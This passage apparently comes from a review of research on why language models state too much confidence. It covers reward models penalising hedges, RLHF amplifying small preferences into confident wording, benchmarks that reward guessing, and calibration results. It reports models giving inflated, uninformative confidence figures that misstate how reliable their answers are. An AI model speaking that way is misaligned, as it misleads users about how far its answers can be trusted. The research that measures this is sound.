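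Even if the inference is reasonable, it makes a poor training target because the language model can simply delete the hedge. A human rater's reliance on confidence has the same problem.

### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from the reward models without retraining them. They recorded the activations in the final layer for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that points from direct answers toward hedged ones. For any new response with activations h, they replaced h with

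h − α(p·h)p

before the reward model computed its score. The term p·h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction. With α = 1, the operation removes that component completely and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Most of the penalty disappeared. The accuracy lost to a hedge had ranged from 9.4 to 30.6 points, and now ranged from −3.6 to 1.8. The method nearly guarantees this drop, so it is less impressive than it looks. If the score is a weighted sum of the final activations, as is usual, then removing the average difference between the activations for hedged and direct answers also removes the average difference between their scores. On the examples that define p, the average gap becomes exactly zero, however strong the bias was. Fein and colleagues tested on other questions from the same sets, but with the same phrasing.

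After the removal, the top Skywork model preferred the direct version of a right MMLU answer 65% of the time when it had ranked that answer correctly, but only 34% of the time when it hadn't. The other models showed the same pattern on average, with some exceptions on individual question sets. The reward models' scores therefore did partly reflect whether a hedge was appropriate, but a nearly flat deduction, like the h in the earlier example, had masked this.

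A separate check suggests that the reward models represent this kind of hedging in a simple way. A linear classifier could tell hedged activations from direct ones with an AUROC between 0.81 and 1. Removing a single direction lowered this to between 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. The same approach didn't work for a reward model's tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones, or caused other problems.

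#### Effects on ordinary responses

Fein and colleagues also checked whether the removal damaged the reward models' general ability to pick the better response. They report an average accuracy on RewardBench2 of 70.1% both before and after, but their figures for the individual models average 69.8% after the removal. The OpenAssistant model lost about 2 points, and the others changed by less than 1.

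Hedging also affects which responses win on RewardBench2, where the responses were not written to test it. Fein and colleagues compared the old and new winners in 257 cases, across all five reward models, where removing the direction changed which response won. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rate the uncertainty each response expressed from 1 to 10, without telling it which had won. The new winners averaged 3.29 and the old ones 2.40. The direction, which they found using one stock phrase, therefore captures something about hedging in general.

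But both averages are low, and overall accuracy hardly changed. When two responses differ in many ways, a hedge probably doesn't often decide which one scores higher. In the short-answer test, the responses differed only in hedging, so the near-total preferences overstate how often it would decide a comparison between ordinary responses.

The direction may also contain more than hedging. In one of the Skywork models, removing it reduced the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. Fein and colleagues interpret this kind of narrowing as a sign that the removal eliminated misleading surface features. Alternatively, the direction may overlap with features that make a response good, and the model's other activations may carry enough information to preserve the ranking. The narrower gap could matter in training, because smaller reward differences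 have less influence relative to a fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model.

#### Low, medium and high confidence

In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the right answer and recorded which version scored best. They then measured whether the best-scoring label was higher on questions where the reward model had identified the right answer. They used Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. If a reward model always scored "high" best, the label would give no information about whether the model had identified the right answer.

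For this experiment they removed the directions associated with the three labels, which are different from the hedging direction, and varied the strength α:

| Reward model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
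| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The correlation for the larger Skywork Qwen model more than doubled, from 0.182 to 0.386. Complete removal greatly reduced the correlations for the two Llama-based models, which had started with the highest ones. Their preference for one label over another seems to have contained information about the answer, and removing the directions destroyed it. Half-strength removal improved the correlation for the Llama-based AllenAI model and barely changed it for the Llama-based Skywork model.

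At α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for every model. This is because the formula multiplies the component along each direction by 1 − α, which is −0.5 here, so the operation reverses the component and halves its size instead of removing it.

The best strength therefore depends on the reward model, and developers would need questions with known answers to find it. The experiment also suggests that a preference for high confidence can partly reflect the reward model's learned information, not just bias, and that the extent varies between models.

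### AI judges

When language models act as judges in AI feedback, the way they score hedges can affect the preference data. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built the EMBER benchmark to study this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* Epistemic markers affected the verdicts of every judge they tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges tended to mark down answers that contained a marker, and hedges lowered scores more than strengtheners did. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in the OpenAssistant reward model.

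Developers have more control over an AI judge than over a finished reward model, because they can tell the judge what to look for. For the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 rate responses using written rubrics. In the honesty rubric, they told it to consider whether a response's confidence matches its correctness, and to give the lowest rating to a response that is confident and entirely wrong.

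A judge can apply the rubric properly only if it can identify the correct answers. Otherwise, it may rely on the wording, as people do. Honesty is also only one of four ratings in UltraFeedback, so a judge that gives confident text higher scores on another rating, such as helpfulness, could cancel out the rubric's benefit.

Leng and colleagues found that the implied reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which was trained on UltraFeedback, still favored high confidence scores. UltraFeedback's rubric could affect how the model treats confidence scores only if the rated responses contained them, so this result doesn't show that the rubric failed.

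### Three biases that look alike

The tests cover three separate preferences, though papers often describe all of these results as a bias toward confidence. A scorer may penalize any epistemic marker, including "I'm certain". It may penalize hedges in particular. Or it may favor high confidence scores when responses include them.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence supports the first two, since strengtheners scored below plain text and hedges scored lower still. EMBER shows a similar pattern in AI judges. Leng and colleagues' comparisons of identical responses address only the third, because both versions include a number.

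Fein and colleagues' main test can't separate the first two. It compares hedged sentences with plain ones but not with more confident ones, so some of the penalty could be a reaction to any added phrase. The hedge also adds seven words. They found that the newer reward models penalized long-winded math answers, although those answers were hundreds of words longer. Running the same questions with "I'm completely certain that the answer is" would show how much of the penalty is due to the doubt itself.

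The three preferences would have different effects on a language model. If the reward model penalizes every marker, training should produce plain statements, without "I'm certain" or "I think". If it penalizes only hedges, strengtheners could survive or become more common. If it favors high confidence scores, the main effect should appear when a prompt asks for a score. Only the first preference fully matches the answers chat models gave in 2023, which had almost no markers when the prompt didn't encourage them.

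All of these tests used open reward models or general-purpose judges. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the reward models behind their main chatbots, and they may train them on examples that reward warranted hedges. The open models are also a narrow sample, since three of the five that Fein and colleagues tested share a training method. Even so, the drop in accuracy caused by a hedge varied by a factor of three across these models, so it would be risky to assume a similar drop for a commercial model.

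Fein and colleagues also didn't train a language model using either the original or the corrected scores. Their results show that a hedge can lower a response's score, but not how much a language model would change its wording in training to avoid the lower score.

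## How training turns a biased score into confident wording

Preference training can turn a slight dislike of hedges into a near-total absence of them, because it favors the highest-scoring responses instead of reproducing raters' preferences in proportion. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is often too weak to prevent this.

### How a small preference grows

The RLHF objective trades the score R of a response against the penalty β log(π/π₀). For any prompt, the probabilities that maximize this trade-off have an exact formula:

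π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the maximum, call the right-hand side π*. The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. This divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so no model can achieve a higher objective than π*.

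Now take two versions of the same answer, one with a hedge and one without, and suppose the hedge lowers the score by h. Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

odds of hedging after training = odds before × exp(−h/β)

In the earlier example, raters preferred the unhedged version 54 times in 100, so the reward model learned a gap of about 0.16 points. This is close to the difference that Zhou and colleagues found in preference datasets. Suppose the starting model hedges this answer 30% of the time, for odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β at 0.05, training divides the odds by exp(0.16/0.05), or about 25. The new odds are 0.017, so the trained model hedges 1.7% of the time.

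The raters' own odds were only 54 to 46, or 1.17. Dividing by β inside the exponential raises 1.17 to the power 1/β, which here is the 20th power. The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Training divides the odds of hedging by | Hedging rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 26.7% |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.9% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 9.2 million | about 1 in 20 million |

Only with β at 1 does the model shift its odds by the same factor as the raters' preference. The last two values are realistic. In their PPO runs, Leng and colleagues started with a penalty of 0.05 for Mistral 7B and 0.01 for Llama 3 8B. (A value of β only means something relative to the scale of the rewards, so the same number can be strict with one reward model and loose with another.)

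The penalty has so little effect here because the starting model already gave the unhedged version 70% of the time. Reducing the share of hedged answers from 30% to 1.7% raises the average reward by about 0.045 points and adds a penalty of only about 0.014. The penalty would be far larger if training moved the model to a style it had almost never used.

In principle, DPO gives the same odds as the formula. If the responses in each training pair differ only in the hedge, and the unhedged one is preferred 54% of the time, DPO's loss is lowest when β log(π/π₀) is 0.16 higher for the unhedged response.

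### What the example assumes

The formula describes a model that has finished optimizing, and real training usually stops well before that. Leng and colleagues' PPO runs went through 20,480 prompts once, in batches of 512, so the model had only 40 rounds of writing responses and having them scored. In each round, a gap of 0.16 is also much smaller than the score differences that have nothing to do with hedging.

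The reward's push against hedging also weakens as hedges become rarer. If the model hedges with probability q, the push is proportional to q(1 − q). That is 0.21 at a hedging rate of 30% but only 0.017 at 1.7%, because at the lower rate the model rarely produces a hedge for the reward model to penalize. A real model would therefore probably end up between 30% and 1.7%.

The example also assumes that the score gap is the same for right and wrong answers. If instead a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by 0.16 points and raises the score of a wrong one by 0.16, then with β at 0.05 the optimal policy still hedges on 1.7% of right answers, but its hedging on wrong answers rises from 30% to 91%. The optimization amplifies whatever pattern the scores contain, including a good one, and adds no bias of its own.

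But a language model can follow this better pattern only if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose it can't, and 70% of its answers are right. A hedge then lowers its score by 0.064 points on average, and hedging falls to about 11% on both right and wrong answers. So training with a fair reward model would still remove many deserved hedges.

### Why confidence scores pile up at the top

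Unlike a hedge, a numerical confidence rating is on a scale with a maximum. If the reward rises by the same amount with each step up the scale, regardless of the answer, training multiplies the odds of choosing each rating over the one below it by the same factor.

When confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 10 rise, they get closer together, because the higher scores have less room to increase than the lower ones. If the scale had no upper limit, every answer's score could rise by a similar amount and the answers would keep their ranking.

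If a model states its confidence only as 6, 8 or 10 and β is 0.05, an extra reward of about 0.12 points per step would make each step up ten times more likely relative to the step below.

| | States 6 | States 8 | States 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, before | 20% | 40% | 40% | 8.4 |
| Wrong answers, before | 50% | 30% | 20% | 7.4 |
| Right answers, after | 0.5% | 9% | 90.5% | 9.8 |
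| Wrong answers, after | 2% | 13% | 85% | 9.7 |

The model is no more accurate than before, so its calibration gets worse. AUROC also falls, from 0.67 to 0.53, because most comparisons between a right answer and a wrong one are now ties at 10.

The model's probabilities for the three numbers still differ a little between right and wrong answers. Someone who could read those probabilities could recover some of the lost information, but a user who sees only "10" can't. Leng and colleagues looked at these probabilities in one of their PPO models, at the point in its response where the confidence score goes, and the probability of 10 stood out.

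### Llama 3 and Mistral before and after PPO

Leng and colleagues first compared two pairs of publicly available models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. One pair was an SFT version of Llama 3 8B and a PPO version of it, and the other was Tulu 2 7B and its DPO version. The researchers prompted each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The SFT models gave a broad range of scores, while the PPO and DPO models mostly gave scores near the top of the scale. The pattern was similar on five other question sets.

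This looks like the pile-up in the example, but rewarding high confidence scores may not have caused it directly. If the models wrote few or no confidence scores during training, the reward model could rarely, if ever, have rewarded high ones. The shift could instead be a side effect of learning to sound sure in ordinary prose.

They then ran PPO themselves in two ways. Ordinary PPO used prompts that never asked for confidence. In a second version, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same uncorrected reward model, so its bias toward high numbers could act directly. These are the results on CommonsenseQA when the models answered without explaining their reasoning:

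| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 | 92.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 | 93.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO with scored confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.511 | 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 77.4% | 0.163 | 0.560 | 93.7% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO | 77.5% | 0.177 | 0.559 | 95.2% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO with scored confidence | 77.6% | 0.177 | 0.567 | 95.3% |

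The last column isn't in the paper, but it helps separate confidence from accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence it uses, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on that average.

Ordinary PPO had a more mixed effect on calibration than Leng and colleagues describe. They write that it made calibration worse, with higher ECE and lower AUROC, but for Llama 3, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons across the six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning, including on CommonsenseQA. For Mistral, ECE rose on five of the six sets when the model answered directly, though usually by very little.

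The last column suggests that Llama 3's ECE fell because its accuracy rose by almost five points while its stated confidence seems to have risen by only about one, which narrowed the gap between them. The same pattern is stronger in a Llama 3 model trained with DPO. On CommonsenseQA, its accuracy rose from 55% to 69% and its ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.30, but accuracy plus ECE rose from 94% to 99%. ECE alone can therefore hide a rise in stated confidence when training also makes the model more accurate.

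The SFT models were already very overconfident. Llama 3's SFT version apparently expressed about 93% confidence but was right 72% of the time, so ordinary PPO added little to the overconfidence. The SFT version's broader spread of scores wasn't very informative either, with an AUROC of 0.589, not far above chance.

The clearest change came when the reward model scored the confidence numbers. Llama 3's AUROC fell almost to chance, and its stated confidence rose to nearly 100%. On grade-school math problems that it had to answer without any working, this version was right only 10% of the time. Its AUROC there was 0.5, and its accuracy and ECE added up to 100%, as they would if it gave its confidence as "10" every time. This fits the formula well. The extra prompts alone probably don't explain the change, because training on such prompts with a corrected reward model didn't produce the same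 collapse.

Mistral hardly changed when its reward model scored the numbers. Leng and colleagues had given it a starting penalty five times as strong as Llama 3's and a learning rate one fifth as high, both of which would keep it closer to its starting point. The small change is what the formula would predict, but the two models also had different reward models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

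### Hedges and strengtheners in older models

Zhou and colleagues made the main comparison of wording across training stages, using models available in 2023. They compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: davinci (base), text-davinci-002 (which they class as SFT) and text-davinci-003 (RLHF). They also compared Meta's LLaMA-2 base models with the chat versions, which were trained with both SFT and RLHF.

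The base models wrote more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF models did the reverse. In the GPT-3 comparison, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, still favored hedges, so the reversal seems to have come with RLHF. The Llama 2 comparison can't separate the two stages, but it fits the earlier, preliminary evidence that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the quality of its output explained.

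At first, it seems odd that RLHF would lead to more strengtheners than hedges, because Zhou and colleagues found that raters slightly preferred plain text to text with strengtheners.

Under the formula, the odds between any two kinds of wording depend only on the gap between their scores, even if a third kind scores higher than both. Hedged text did worse than strengthened text with both the raters and the OpenAssistant reward model. Training against scores like these would make both hedges and strengtheners rarer compared with plain statements, but hedges would decline much more.

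Most of the prompts in this comparison asked for expressions of certainty or uncertainty, which discouraged plain statements. The model mostly had to choose between strengtheners and hedges, so a bias against hedges would look like a preference for strengtheners. Without such a prompt, the same model could write "The answer is Nouakchott."

This reconstruction is plausible but untested. OpenAI and Meta trained these systems with reward models other than OpenAssistant's, and Zhou and colleagues had no access to them.

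### What before-and-after comparisons leave open

A difference between two training stages shows that something in the later stage changed the model, but not that the reward for confident wording was the cause. The stages also differ in their prompts, the kind of responses the model practices, and the format it learns to follow. A chat model may hedge less because it has learned to give short, direct answers to test questions, or because it has become better at answering them.

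Leng and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their own PPO runs because they know which SFT model each run started from. But a reward model gives a single score to the whole response. When ordinary PPO raises both accuracy and stated confidence, we can't tell from the results how much of the rise in confidence came from the reward model's bias toward confident wording and how much came from the other features it rewards.

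Fein and colleagues made the best measurements of reward model bias, but they didn't train language models on the scores they measured, so their results don't fill this gap. They note that the starting model, the algorithm and the way it samples responses may also affect how far such biases spread. In a direct test, researchers would train the same SFT model on the same prompts, once with each of two reward models that differ only in how they score hedges, and then count the hedges in the trained models' ordinary answers.

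### Stated confidence in newer models

The models in these comparisons are all old by current standards. Humanity's Last Exam measures stated confidence in newer models from many companies. It has 2,500 very hard academic questions that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety collected from specialists. Each model has to give a final answer and estimate its confidence in it. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) compares the two using root-mean-square calibration error. This is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so large gaps count for more.

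When the benchmark came out in early 2025, the models tested had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80%. The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives Scale AI's figures as of February 18, 2026. The last column again adds accuracy and calibration error, which gives the highest average confidence consistent with the other two figures:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
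| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46% | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83% | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5% | 77% | 82% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80% | 84% |

Overconfidence on this test has shrunk. The three most accurate models have calibration errors of 46% to 50%, compared with more than 80% for the first models tested. But most of the improvement seems to come from better answers, not lower confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 is 30 points more accurate than Nova Pro and its calibration error is 34 points lower, but the upper limits on their average confidence are almost the same, at 80% and 84%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has both the highest accuracy in the list and the highest upper limit on average confidence.

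This makes calibration error a poor guide to whether a model has learned to express doubt. If a model always gives 90% as its confidence, its calibration error is 80 points when it gets 10% of the questions right and 10 points when it gets 80% right.

Some models give much lower confidence than others with similar accuracy. On Scale AI's August 2025 leaderboard, one model with 20.3% accuracy had a calibration error of 34%, while another with 21.6% accuracy had an error of 72%. The first model's average confidence can't have been above about 54%. A model can therefore be less overconfident on very hard questions than most models are. The 34% error is also lower than any in the February 2026 list, so calibration hasn't improved steadily.

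The absolute numbers probably overstate how overconfident these models are in everyday use. Contributors could only submit questions that several leading models had already failed, which favors questions that sound answerable but mislead models. The answer key may also contain errors, which would cause some confident right answers to be counted as confident mistakes. The research organization FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated this. But those subjects make up only part of the exam, so errors in them couldn't explain a gap of 46 points or more.

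The February 2026 figures also don't cover the models these companies have released since. They measure a number the model gives when asked, which is weak evidence of whether it would write "I think" in an ordinary conversation.

These figures also can't show whether reward models cause the overconfidence. A company could lower its model's stated confidence with a fairer reward model, with training that scores the confidence number against the right answer, or with different example answers during supervised fine-tuning. Developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their full training recipes or release the versions from before preference training, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison that Leng and colleagues made with Llama 3.

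## Other causes of overconfident wording

A language model can sound overconfident even if its raters and reward models score hedges fairly. Benchmarks may favor models that guess, rewards for correct answers may not constrain stated confidence, and the conversation format or habits learned from text may raise it. Stated confidence is too high on average and differs too little between right and wrong answers, and some of these causes explain only one of these problems.

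### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam on which students have no reason to leave a question blank. Guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever the model has any chance of being right. If that chance is 20%, a guess earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0.

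Suppose two models reliably answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. One answers "I don't know" to all 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 8 right and scores about 68, but it also gives about 32 wrong answers. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses.

A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c points, a model with a probability p of being right earns an average of

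p − (1 − p)c

by answering. This is better than the zero it gets for abstaining when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1 point, answering pays only above 50%, and a guess with a 20% chance loses 0.6 points on average. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%.

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold t first, setting the penalty at t/(1 − t), and stating the threshold and the penalty in the question's instructions. (They give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

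"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, but the rubric may still rank "I don't know" below an answer with some invented facts.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it better explains why models don't abstain than why they don't hedge. This kind of grading encourages a model to answer, but it doesn't encourage the model to drop "I think", because "B, I think" normally scores the same as "B" on a multiple-choice test.

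Kalai and colleagues also didn't test experimentally whether benchmark scores made any particular model less willing to abstain. Any such effect depends on how developers use the scores. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They describe this as an illustration, not a full survey, and companies may measure calibration without publishing it. But if developers mostly compare models on accuracy, nothing offsets the points a model gains by guessing.

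### Rewards for right answers

Developers can also use right-or-wrong scoring as a training reward. For math problems, code and questions with known answers, they can replace the reward model with an automatic check that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) states that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses such rewards.

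This reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, whether the model adds "100% sure" or "20% sure". If a penalty holds the model near its starting point, the optimal policy keeps the original odds between the two wordings, because they score the same. In theory, this training should neither raise nor lower stated confidence.

In practice, confidence went up. Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. They asked this version of the model for its confidence only after training. They also tested it on six other question sets:

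| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, after training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets, after training | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model always states 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its error rate. After training, the error rates of 37.0% and 46.1% matched the Brier scores. The trained model must therefore have stated 100% or close to it nearly every time, even though a third of the HotpotQA questions lacked both relevant paragraphs.

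This is the clearest evidence for a cause other than reward model bias, because the training used no human raters or learned reward model. But the base model was already very overconfident. Its accuracy and ECE add up to about 93% in both tests, so training raised its confidence only slightly.

The results also don't explain why confidence rose when the reward didn't depend on it. Damani and colleagues left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing kept the wording close to that model's. They note that the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning, which inflates the token probabilities of the final answer. This could also inflate stated confidence, but they didn't test it.

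As developers do more training with right-or-wrong rewards relative to preference training, the reward model's treatment of hedges will probably account for less of the final wording. Correcting a reward model's bias can't fix overconfidence that comes from a stage without a reward model. A right-or-wrong reward also doesn't restore useful hedges that an earlier stage removed. Comparisons between a base model and a finished reasoning model also become harder to interpret, because a gap between them may reflect both kinds of training.

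### Answers in the model's own turn

Developers train chat models on conversations in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this format causes overconfidence. They used six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. ("Instruction-tuned" here covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning and any reinforcement learning.)

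On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the base models' token-probability confidence had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06. The instruction-tuned models averaged 0.19 with the same plain-text prompts and 0.22 with the chat format. Most of the increase in error therefore came from changes to the models themselves, and the chat format added a little more.

The format had a larger effect when the researchers asked about confidence directly. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they stated a percentage and 27 points when they used a scale of verbal labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences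 of 11 and 22 points.

The higher confidence can't have been justified, because only one of the four options was right and the researchers tested all of them in both positions. A consistent model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's message.

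Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in their own turn as one they must have had good reason to give. Chat models tend to agree with users, so flattery could easily have explained the opposite result. However, the researchers changed the wording of the prompts as well as the position of the answer. When they asked for a percentage, they wrote "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, so the effect may come partly from the word "your".

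A chatbot's answers normally appear in its own turn, so this effect could raise stated confidence in nearly every conversation. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. On MMLU, the difference in stated percentages was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

The own-answer effect may also be partly due to reward bias. If preference training rewards an assistant for standing by its answers, a model could learn to express more confidence in whatever appears in the assistant's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't compare models before and after preference training, so their results can't rule this out.

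### Habits learned from text

A base model learns to state confidence by predicting text that people wrote. If people in that text rarely use "90% sure" for claims that turn out right 90% of the time, the model probably won't learn to use it that way either.

Base models state their confidence poorly. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models for percentages, the average ECE was 0.39, even though the models' token probabilities were well calibrated. The average was 0.61 for the instruction-tuned models in the chat format. These figures are especially high because the researchers asked about all four options, so a model that always said 100% would have an ECE of 0.75. Still, much of the error was there before any fine-tuning or preference training.

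Base models can be poorly calibrated without being highly confident. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models rate how likely they were to answer a question correctly, without answering it. In one experiment, the average ratings of three base models ranged from 45% to 67%, depending on the model and the question set. (In another, the averages for Llama and Mistral were lower, between 19% and 43%.) The instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen averaged about 88%.

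This suggests that later training raises confidence, but it doesn't establish how high confidence is at the start. Qwen2.5-7B, one of Miao and Ungar's base models, averaged between 59% and 67% confidence. The same model appears to have stated more than 90% in Damani and colleagues' tests, where it worked through each problem first. The questions and prompts also differed, so a base model may look cautious in one study and overconfident in another.

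#### Favorite numbers

Chat models use only a small part of the confidence scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, in 42% of cases, and was right in 85% of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those.

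These numbers don't seem to measure the model's uncertainty, because they don't adjust as they should when the scale changes. A model that gives 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 should give 92 on a scale from 60 to 100, since both are four fifths of the way up. But when Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' responses stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. The models also kept favoring round numbers on unusual scales, such as 0 to 73.

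*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people also treat multiples of five as approximate, and often use them when they don't know the exact value. A model could pick up this habit from human writing. Dai and Wang suggest that the habit may reflect how often particular numbers appear in pretraining text, but the models they tested had all been trained further after pretraining.

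Later training can also make models favor or avoid certain numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies how models choose a number from a range. Base models chose multiples of ten about as often as expected, while tuned models almost never chose them. But chat models favor multiples of ten when they give confidence scores, so a general preference for round numbers can't explain those scores.

A preference for round numbers could explain why a model gives a confidence score of 95 instead of 93, but not why it gives one that high instead of 60. That would also require a tendency to choose high numbers.

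The confidence that models state also depends on the persona they adopt. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as people of different races, genders and ages. Their stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, but their accuracy stayed the same. Models that partly imitate how confident different people sound in text would show this pattern. A reward for confidence alone explains it less well, because it should raise confidence for every persona.

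Imitation of pretraining text is a weaker explanation for the lack of hedges in ordinary answers. The base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more hedges than strengtheners, so something after pretraining must have reversed the pattern.

#### Confidence that ignores the answer

A model might state high confidence because it takes little account of the answer it has just given. To test this in *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) gave instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B the same question with different answers. For open-ended trivia questions, they used up to 30 of the model's own answers. For each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible confidence rating.

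They compared these sets of probabilities using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and about 0.69 if they don't overlap at all. Most values were close to 0, so replacing Port Vila with Luganville would usually have little effect on the stated confidence. Confidence also stayed high when Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with meaningless padding.

Fine-tuning the models to make confidence depend more on the answer lowered Gemma's ECE on the trivia questions from 0.22 to 0.06 and raised its AUROC from 0.53 to 0.77. The full method also trained the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so some of the improvement would be expected whatever had caused the overconfidence.

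A simpler version of the method trained the model to give different confidence ratings to a right and a wrong answer, without specifying which should be higher. Even this reduced Gemma's ECE to 0.09, compared with 0.23 for a version trained only to produce the right answers. However, when nearly all the ratings are at the top of the scale, making two of them differ means lowering at least one, so the improvement may come partly from lower confidence overall.

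Seo and colleagues call this failure to use the answer a primary cause of overconfidence. It explains why confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones, but not why confidence is high, since a model that didn't use its answer could just as easily output 50% every time. Something else must raise confidence, which could be a reward for confidence, the own-answer effect or a habit learned from text. Seo and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the problem starts in pretraining or later.

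### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could separate reward bias from the other causes by training three copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, with rewards that score hedges differently. The first copy would get the ordinary reward, which penalizes hedges. Hedges would not affect the second copy's score. For the third, a hedge would lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one.

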